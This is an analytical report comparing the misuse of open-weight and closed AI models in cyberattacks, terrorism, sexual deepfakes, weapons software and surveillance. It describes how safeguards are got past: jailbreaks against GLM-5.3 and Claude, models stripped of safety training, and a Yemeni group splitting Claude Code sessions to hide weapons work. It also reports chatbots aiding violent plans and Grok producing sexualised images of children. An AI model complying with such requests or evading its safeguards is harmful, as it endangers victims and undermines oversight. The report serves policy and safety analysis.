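GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, is the clearest example so far. Anthropic had released its Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites figures from their analysis showing that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts,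 compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second test, which involved taking control of other programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, its predecessor, had scored zero. This was Anthropic's assessment of a competitor's model, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Open models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months in cyber ability, so the observation that most open models are harmless gives limited reassurance about future releases. How much it reassures also depends on the crime, because a fraudster who wants polite, fluent emails doesn't need one of the most capable models.

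Nathan Lambert, who defends open models in his newsletter Interconnects, observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time. Investigators may also be unable to tell which model an attacker used, and the developer of an open model has no logs of private use to give them. Lambert reopened the question on 30 October, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), though the flaws he lists there are not evidence of attacks with open models.

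### The cost of hardware

Running a model well takes computing power and tools as well as its weights. Lambert argues that critics overlook this, according to 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*. He has a point about the largest models. GLM-5.3 has hundreds of billions of weights, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. Many people who could download it therefore couldn't run it at home.

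Attackers who don't own the hardware to run an open model can rent it, and a single task may cost little. AISI estimated that, at developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the Claude models it tested alongside them. These prices are for hosted services, whose operators can still ban customers, but they suggest that computing costs alone won't deter a criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars.

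Some hosts offer models with their safeguards removed. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that presents its service as one for cybersecurity defenders. Customers use it through a web browser, so they don't need special hardware. People who can't afford the hardware to run a model themselves have to rely on a host, which could keep records and ban criminals. This can restore some of the control that the developer gave up, but only if the host is willing to use it, and it doesn't cover anyone who can afford private machines.

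Meta's claim that two high-end desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open suggests that the barrier is also getting lower. In July 2026, Lawfare urged governments to prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on their desk. It called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to focus on strengthening cybersecurity.

If that is right, keeping a model closed may only delay misuse, but a delay can be valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders who had early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models of similar ability became widely available. Whether such a delay justifies withholding a model depends partly on whether defenders use the time to repair the flaws they find, since attackers can still exploit any that remain.

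### When closed safeguards fail

Closed models fail too, as the July letter's signatories pointed out. Stokel-Walker reported in October 2026 that a jailbroken Claude would explain how to manipulate an election. A researcher quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* also cautioned that the weaknesses her team found might not be unique to open models.

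These failures show that closed models aren't safe, but open release could still make misuse worse if closed safeguards fail less often or if developers can do more about the failures. Fasano and colleagues offer some evidence that closed safeguards fail less often. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open model, between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. However, Anthropic was testing its own products, and the result doesn't show how Claude would fare against more skilled attackers. The tests also compared heavily protected closed models with a lightly protected open one, and other pairs might differ less.

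A more general advantage of closed models is that their developers can respond to misuse. Anthropic can repair Claude's safeguards after a failure, while Z.ai cannot repair the copies of GLM-5.3 already in circulation. But a closed developer has to notice the misuse and be willing to act. If it ignores its logs or leaves abusive accounts open, its customers can do much the same harm as people with a private copy of an open model.

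## The view that misuse happens either way

Some people think the choice between open and closed models matters less than advocates of either suppose, because anyone who intends harm will use whatever model is available. On this view, criminals don't care whether a developer makes a profit or which licence it chose, so neither explains why misuse happens.

There is plenty of evidence that people misuse both open and closed models. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, about its use of AI. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said they used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The group therefore used models whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek's, as well as models whose weights are not, such as Anthropic's Claude. Its AI units managed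 paid subscriptions on several platforms and switched accounts if a company blocked one.

Other extremists also use or recommend commercial chatbots. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes some who share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. In June 2025, the magazine of the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan advised its readers on using AI safely. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, report that the advice dealt mainly with online chatbots and, despite the writer's worries about surveillance, cautiously recommended Brave Leo, a commercial one, as the most secure.

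Ordinary cybercriminals also prefer well-known products. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a large archive of cybercrime forums for discussions of AI, found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed 3,203 of them closely. Most of the criminals who had adopted AI were using mainstream, legitimate products. They were much less successful with "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards. People claiming to have developed one of the best-known dark AI services said, as it left the market, that anyone could do as well with a jailbroken ChatGPT. The service was built on GPT-J, a free open model.

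Much of this crime is also older than the tools. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the underground forum Dread, describes a trade that already existed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so no developer's business model or licence created it.

### The profit motive

Some critics blame misuse on commercial AI specifically. A company has reasons to tolerate misuse, because safeguards cost money to build, refusals annoy paying customers, and the harmful use itself sometimes attracts customers. Hughes and colleagues point to the Grok image generator, which was promoted as having very few restrictions on sexualised content and which people used to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

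Companies also neglect dangers they know about. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten commercial chatbots, and SOFX reported the results in *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. Steven Adler, who once led safety work at OpenAI, told CNN that companies would know about these problems but had not necessarily invested in protections. CCDH's chief executive accused the companies of "choosing negligence".

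However, it is hard to blame the profit motive alone for the results of the same test, because these companies all want to make money but their products behaved quite differently. Anthropic's Claude refused to help in 68% of its responses and actively discouraged violence in 76% of tests, while Snapchat's My AI refused in 54% of exchanges.

Companies have commercial reasons to police misuse too. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that a major attack planned with AI could turn the public against the technology and bring heavy-handed regulation. Companies also risk lawsuits. British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI for not reporting violent ChatGPT activity by a young person who later carried out a school shooting, according to DW. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations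 Involving Radicalization to Violence?* adds that OpenAI allegedly failed to contact local police even though its safety team had recommended it.

These incentives favour some safeguards over others. A company that wants to protect its reputation may well concentrate on the disasters people fear most. Brobst credits AI companies with hiring specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but sees much less effort against guns and conventional explosives, which kill thousands of people every year.

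Criminals are probably not very valuable customers. Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in resold chatbot accounts, with forum users looking for cheap premium access and ways to get round bans. A company would lose little income by closing those accounts, and more by tightening rules that millions of ordinary customers notice.

Giving a model away doesn't stop people from profiting from its misuse either, because others can charge for access to it. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, and about 71% of them charged users through subscriptions or credits. One, an erotic role-play service called Muah.AI, offered memberships from $19.99 to $99.99 a month and renamed the free models it used, apparently to hide where they came from.

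Nearly half of the 52 applications used a model commercially even though its licence prohibited this. A developer can therefore ban commercial use in the licence and still have the model used in a paid product.

The same applications mix open and closed models. About 71% of them also offered a closed model or an open one with its safeguards intact, and Muah.AI's more expensive memberships included GPT-4. Lin and colleagues started from applications that advertised uncensored services, so their figures don't describe AI businesses in general. The researchers also class all erotic role-play and storytelling as malicious, including services for consenting adults. Only ten of the 52 applications offered help with hacking or malicious code.

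### A terrorism test of 27 models

Tech Against Terrorism, the London non-profit that Hadley directs, paid for the most direct comparison of open and closed models, a pilot test whose results it published in July 2026. The test covered 23 open-weight models and four closed ones from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. They ranged from small models to the developers' largest.

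The testers listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and covered 26 of them in this first run. They sent each request as a single question, without trying to jailbreak the model or asking again after a refusal. In some requests the user stated an intent to cause harm, in some the user gave no harmful purpose, and in others the user claimed to be a researcher. The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses. To measure uplift, they compared what the model supplied with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time.

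Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that about a third of model responses (32%, according to DW) gave a would-be attacker real help beyond what an ordinary search would provide. Models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the material anyway, so counting refusals by their first sentence would overstate the models' safety.

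Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the same user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content of the requests was the same. Anyone can make that claim, and a model answering a single question cannot check it.

Protection also varied by subject, with models refusing about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. This only partly fits Brobst's complaint about conventional weapons, since explosives are conventional too. Developers may have trained their models on the questions they expected.

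Tech Against Terrorism concluded that "open versus closed was not the dividing line" between safer and less safe models. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and the Chinese developer MiniMax came close behind. Two models from Mistral, the French developer that signed the July letter, ranked near the bottom.

But two of the lowest-ranked models were stripped ones, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The testers had included them among the 23 open-weight models as a worst case. The other 21 were in roughly the state their developers intended, and the finding about open and closed models makes sense for them. It doesn't apply once a user has stripped a model, which users can do at home only with open models.

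The test also leaves out most of what a closed developer can do. A single question mainly shows whether a model has learned to refuse. It doesn't show whether the company would notice somebody asking about explosives 50 times, or how it would respond. The Boko Haram interviews suggest that account bans may not stop an organised group with money and outside help, though they could still stop a teenager with one account.

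The sample included only four closed models, so one model's good or bad result could change the finding for the whole category. Claude's high ranking is weak evidence about other closed models, as is Falcon3's about other open ones. The testers used only English text. Tech Against Terrorism considers its figures a minimum, because real users can rephrase a request or keep pressing after a refusal. But the testers graded only the written answers, and someone who gets a useful answer may still be unable to carry out an attack.

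### Recorded plots and the sceptics

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks real cases, and by July 2026 it had listed more than 30 in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. They involved at least 11 different AI tools, and the group links them to more than 70 deaths. The link means only that somebody used AI in connection with the attack, not that those people would have lived if the attacker hadn't had a chatbot.

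Many researchers doubt that AI has made much difference so far. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found no publicly available case in which generative AI had given attackers an ability that would have been hard to get otherwise. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect the effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with low-level attackers becoming modestly more competent. They point out that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, which AI can't remove.

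Juelich's study is only partial evidence against this view. The former Boko Haram members described stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks, but HSToday notes that the study neither measured the improvement nor claimed that AI had enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Hadley concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information. He worries more about the conversation with the AI, and told DW that "a bomb-making coach" is very different from a bomb-making manual.

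Small gains can still matter when many people get them. Broekaert and Clarke think AI only moderately increases the severity of the more likely scenarios, but warn that minor efficiency improvements can add up to large effects.

The sceptics' view that terrorists are cautious and practical also gives a reason to worry about open models. Broekaert and Clarke cite Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists choose technologies that are cheap, easy to get, simple to use and easy to conceal. A small stripped model on a laptop fits most of that description. It may still be less capable and harder to set up than a chatbot in a web browser, which would help explain why the groups studied so far have mostly used commercial services. If open models become more capable and easier to set up, terrorists' preference for convenience could lead them to switch.

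### Why misuse on both sides doesn't mean equal misuse

This evidence refutes the claim that openness would end misuse, since people misuse open models directly and businesses build abusive products on them. It also refutes the claim that keeping every model closed would end misuse.

Even if people misuse both open and closed models, the choice between them may still affect how much harm results. Locks are useful even though burglars get into some locked houses. To compare open and closed models, we would need to know how often people misuse each kind, relative to how much they use it, and how much harm that misuse causes. Even if two models attracted the same number of criminals, one could allow far more serious crimes.

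The idea that people use whatever is at hand also depends on how easily they can switch. A trained terrorist unit with several accounts probably can, but many would-be criminals are less determined. Hughes and colleagues found that jailbreaking mainstream chatbots became much more frustrating after late 2024. Working methods were harder to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. They concluded, to their surprise, that safeguards were making it harder for beginners to use AI for crime on a large scale.

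Some forum users responded by sharing jailbreaks for open models that they could run offline. Such a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. But Hughes and colleagues describe these models as slower, generally much less useful, and demanding on hardware. Their observations end in December 2025, before the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so people who leave closed services now probably face smaller drawbacks.

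Safeguards make less difference when a request looks innocent. Most of the useful coding help that Hughes and colleagues saw people discuss was generic, and skilled programmers could get it without jailbreaking a model. For this kind of work, misuse quite plausibly happens at similar rates whether models are open or closed. The argument is much weaker for requests that a closed service would recognise and block, such as detailed help with a weapon.

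### Misuse that nobody counts

Rates of misuse for open and closed models are hard to compare because the operator of a closed model can publish the abuse it finds in its logs, while private copies of an open model leave no central record. A well-run closed service may therefore have far more publicly documented abuse than an open model with just as many abusers.

Totals of known crimes could be misleading. Suppose the public knows of 20 crimes committed with a closed model and two with an open one. If half of the crimes with the closed model came to light, the true total is 40. If only one in 50 did for the open model, the true total is 100. Nobody knows the real proportions, and the open model could just as easily have the lower true total.

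The public record of closed-model misuse has gaps too. DW points out that police and intelligence agencies often don't say how an attacker used AI. When they do, they often name ChatGPT, as in the 2025 Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing. But ChatGPT is one of the most widely used chatbots, so it would appear in many cases even if its users were no more dangerous than those of other chatbots.

Download counts don't measure misuse. Lin and colleagues classify Mistral-7B-v0.1 as uncensored and report more than 19 million downloads, but it is an ordinary base model without safety training, released for other developers to build on.

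Court records and seized computers can help, because a private model may leave traces on its owner's machine. Researchers can also study offenders directly, as Juelich did through interviews and Hughes and colleagues did through forums. These methods don't depend on a company's logs, so they allow a fairer comparison between the two kinds of model. But Juelich spoke to former members of one organisation, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people who use AI effectively may have good reason not to post about it.

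## Sexual images made with open and closed generators

Fake sexual images allow the closest comparison between the two kinds of release, because people have made huge numbers of them with both open and closed models. The main open generators are Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, and a newer family called Flux. The best-known closed case is Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, which users of X used to make sexual images of women and children around New Year 2026. Casper, who works on AI safeguards at MIT, thinks non-consensual sexual images, including those of children, are among the first truly widespread harms of AI.

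### Stable Diffusion and its descendants

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on a dataset containing links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 wherever feasible, unless someone had added safeguards. About a year later, people were still downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). Many of them surely had innocent purposes, but the figure shows that a warning has little effect once a model is popular.

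Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai's records up to December 2024 for models that uploaders had labelled as depicting a celebrity. They found 34,439, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. All were variants, meaning versions of a general image generator that somebody had fine-tuned, in this case to depict a particular real person. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women and one depicted a man. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

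The researchers also manually checked 15,349 of the more popular Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants depicted a real person, compared with 29% of the Flux variants. Flux came out in August 2024, and uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month. By December, 44% of the new Flux variants in the Civitai sample depicted real people. People seem to have quickly adopted Flux, a better open generator, to depict real people.

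The count has limits. Hawkins and colleagues made no images with the models, for ethical reasons, so they inferred each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Only about 15% of the celebrity models on Civitai carried the most common suggestive tag, but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to mention that purpose. At the time, the site allowed the models themselves as long as the sample images on their pages were decent. The number of downloads is also a poor measure of the number of images, since one copy can produce any number. The count leaves out models that people shared only in private groups.

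A website can limit some of the public supply. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded celebrity models, one had uploaded 975, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the busiest uploaders could help. Civitai was stricter about children. The researchers found no variants there meant to produce photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. But many models of real people remained available as copies on Hugging Face after Civitai's 2025 ban.

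### Sexual images of children

Offenders who want models trained to depict children can find them elsewhere. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them removed, found 202 such models on one dark web forum in December 2025. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), they included models that imitate known abuse victims, child actors and young sports stars. Some offenders give away models trained on abuse images of a survivor the charity calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties, and strangers can use these models to make new images of her as a child.

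The IWF calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate this material. These systems run on the offender's own computer, where no company screens requests or looks for criminal images. The IWF's claim is well informed because it comes from analysts who read offenders' forums, but the charity doesn't break down the images by model, and nobody has measured what share comes from open models. Files sometimes contain traces of the software that produced them, but people can remove these.

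The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the two years' totals are comparable, still images fell by about a third, from around 7,000 to around 4,600.

The number of still images then rose again. The IWF assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025 (bdnews24, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). All these figures cover only images the analysts found, and they combine images from open and closed generators. The IWF expects the true scale to be much larger because offenders keep models on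 private devices and exchange them over encrypted networks.

The same forums offer some evidence that control over a model deters people. IWF analysts saw offenders advise one another not to use hosted generators such as Grok, and some forums banned anyone who tried. These are committed offenders, the group one might least expect a safeguard to discourage, but they were deterred mainly by the fear that a company would keep records and that police could trace them. Most of them could avoid hosted generators because they had an alternative that kept no records.

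Offenders also use closed models. In January 2026, an offender posted 16 images and claimed to have made them with Grok. Analysts judged three of them illegal under British law but could not confirm where they came from. The IWF also found forum users who had asked closed chatbots for technical help with open image generators while hiding their purpose. The chatbots' operators had a chance to notice, but each request may have looked like an ordinary software question.

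### The Grok images

xAI has published the weights of some older Grok language models, but people could reach its image generator only through services that xAI or X controlled. In late 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes how a picture and a few words were enough to undress a child or put one in a sexual pose. Grok then posted the result on the same social network, where the victim and her acquaintances could see it.

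The most widely quoted estimate, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X over 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period, then scaled up the results. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

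Both estimates are enormous, but the figure for children is imprecise because it rests on about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could make it roughly 20% too high or too low. The group also counted sexualised images, a broader category than illegal ones that includes, for example, adults in revealing clothes. It did not check whether each image showed a real person or whether that person had agreed. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the estimate does.

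Grok was still producing sexualised images of famous women and minors on 7 January, according to *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026). Two days later, X limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could abuse it but also made it a paid feature. On 14 January, after governments had threatened action, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

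X and xAI could have acted much earlier. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that the company had removed safeguards or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value.

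In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform after the changes. A month later, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament whom users had targeted, asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). The case could help decide whether an AI company is liable for what its model produces.

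Regulators moved quickly at first and then slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the case in October. Vergnolle treated the European Commission's own investigation as unfinished on 3 December. She sees it as a test of the whole law, since few kinds of content are as plainly illegal as child abuse images.

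### What a restriction can reach

When X restricted Grok, the new rule applied to every user. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, the developer of Flux, have no equivalent way to restrict copies of their models that people have already downloaded. If xAI had published the weights of its image generator in December, the January restrictions would have applied only to people who kept using X.

Grok, however, was easier to misuse than open models usually are. Someone who wants to use Stable Diffusion privately has to find a model and install it. Grok was available directly beneath photographs on a social network, so people with no technical skill, and perhaps no plan to abuse anyone, could make sexual images on impulse. A closed product built into a social network can therefore cause more harm in two weeks than an open model that is harder to use, even though the product's operator has far better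 means of preventing that harm. Those means help only if the operator is willing to use them or a government can force it to.

Journalists, researchers and victims reported this fault within days without needing Grok's weights, because the images were public. The case therefore gives little support to the argument that openness makes AI safer by letting outsiders find faults. Publishing the weights would have let outsiders study the generator more closely, but it would not have given them any power over what X offered its users.

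### Nudify services

"Nudify" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, can combine features of closed and open generators. Customers use them through a website or an app, so the operator controls access and could refuse requests or keep records. But the operator may have built the service on a model that someone else released for free. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 such websites in 2025. It estimated that they had 18.5 million visitors a month and might together earn up to $36 million a year.

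Less is known about which models nudify services use. San Francisco's city attorney, who sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024, alleged that the sites relied on adapted versions of open-source image generators. This is plausible because operators who use a free model don't have to pay to build one or follow a closed supplier's rules. But operators have little reason to name their models, and customers see only the finished picture. We can't safely assume that every nudify service uses an open model, especially after Grok offered much the same thing with a closed one.

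For a victim, it makes little difference which model produced the image. The IWF quotes a 14-year-old girl who felt as much shame over fake nudes her classmates made of her as she would have over a real photograph. It also cites a British survey in which 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. In the first half of 2026, children in the UK filed 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

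Unlike a person with a private copy of a model, a nudify business needs customers to find and pay it, so app stores, search engines, advertisers and payment companies can cut it off. In February 2026, the IWF and several other child protection organisations called on governments to ban nudify tools everywhere, arguing that they have no legitimate use and that a service allowed in one country can harm children in all the others.

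### Laws against the tools

The European Union now forbids companies to sell or run AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers child sexual abuse material, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) explains. The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide revenue, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026).

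A day later, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too soon to judge a law, but many of these businesses may be hard to find or fine. The Commission has also turned to companies it can reach. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. In Britain, Ofcom warned technology firms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

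The EU ban also requires general AI systems to have adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Both suit a hosted service like Grok much better than a downloadable model.

British law instead targets the person who has the model. The government proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to generate child abuse images. By October 2026 it was illegal to adapt or distribute one, bdnews24 reported. Such a law gives police grounds to act against someone who has such a model before tracing any image to it. It applies only to models designed for abuse, so an ordinary image generator remains legal even though an offender might misuse it.

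When the IWF reviewed American federal law in March 2026, no statute explicitly banned nudify apps or models built to generate child abuse images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Making child abuse images with AI can also be a crime, but one district court had ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of such images. Federal law is therefore hardest to apply to someone who runs an open model at home and doesn't share the images.

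## Cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance and weapons work

Someone can make a fake sexual image with a single request to one model, but cyberattacks, propaganda campaigns, surveillance systems and weapons programmes take weeks or months. The people behind them often use different models for different parts of the work. Some of the best-documented cases involve both a closed model and a model that ran on the actor's own machines.

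Most of the detailed records of misuse come from companies that run closed models, because they can see what their customers ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included suspected state agencies, criminals, spyware vendors and political activists. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical of misuse. The cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no such misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, except in one case of distillation. That may be because Fable has stronger safeguards and the general public can't use Mythos, but the company can report only the misuse it notices.

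### Break-ins with Claude's help

One of the groups appears to have been spying for the Russian state. Anthropic says its findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a team of Russian intelligence hackers. The group used Claude to research targets, run deceptive email campaigns, work inside victims' networks and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also set up AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to test its malware against security products and rework it until the products no longer recognised it.

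The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Defenders usually slow such groups by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the attackers to build new ones. Anthropic argues that when attackers can rebuild their tools automatically, the burden shifts back to the defenders.

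Ordinary criminals worked in a similar way. ShinyHunters is a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Several suspected affiliates used Claude to find exposed passwords, understand unfamiliar computer systems and copy data. They took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the victim to pay. At an airline, they got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers.

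Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the affiliates and passed information to the authorities and victims. A ban stops Claude from helping with the next break-in but doesn't recover stolen data, and some of these attacks went from first access to theft in only hours.

The operations all relied on techniques that defenders had seen before. According to Anthropic, the change was that a few people could now do work that once took a skilled team. In one Chinese group that targeted about 50 organisations, two of the operators were undergraduates. An open model that was equally good at programming could save attackers the same labour.

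### Stolen access keys

A business that builds software on a closed model receives an access key, a secret string that its programs send with every request to identify the business to the model's operator. Anyone who copies the key can use the model under the business's name and at its expense.

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who breaks into computers for political reasons, worked for a month using only stolen access keys that Anthropic's customers had accidentally exposed. The hacktivist switched between the keys, so the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic counted 42 targets, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions, and combined the stolen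 material with older leaks in a dark-web search service. Visitors could use it to search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

ShinyHunters affiliates also found a victim's key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking platforms stole keys from one AI vendor, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal hoped to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but never got access to it. Anthropic says the thieves took all these keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems.

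Thieves sell such keys to brokers, who supply resellers offering cheap access to Claude. One group of resellers also cheated its customers by sending their requests to a different model and stealing their Claude credentials.

Stolen keys weaken the case for closed models. Checking customers' identities does not stop a thief from using a customer's key, and closing the account punishes the victim. But the thief's requests still pass through the developer's machines, which apply safeguards and may keep records. That helps explain how Anthropic could describe the hacktivist's campaign in such detail.

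### Weapons software

A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of software engineers on three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Anthropic says its safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group hid what the software was for and split the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose.

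The group test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours it was using Claude again to try to work out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and companies, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work offline and without Claude.

Outsiders have usually learned about weapons programmes like this from recovered hardware and public records, often long after the engineers did the work. Anthropic saw this one while it was still going on, which is an advantage of a closed service, even though the service's safeguards let some of the work through.

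In two other cases, people used Claude to build weapons software that included models of their own. A small freelance team in Russia worked on a swarm of attack drones, each with a small language model on board that could choose targets, including people, and order the drone to explode without asking a human. The team ran simulations and loaded code onto real circuit boards. In China, a defence researcher built software for planning attacks on air defences, changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, and connected it to a language model on an internal network. Anthropic doesn't name the local models, but both projects probably started from open weights, because training a capable language model from scratch is expensive.

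### The surveillance platform in Mali

Lakana 360 is a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État. According to Anthropic, a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering. The platform monitors all three of the country's mobile networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards in total.

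The system collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can identify a person by voice even if they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer when people are meeting secretly. Officials can put people on watch lists that track whether they enter particular areas, and can match them against the national biometric register. When an official enters a phone number, a language model writes an intelligence dossier on the person who uses that number.

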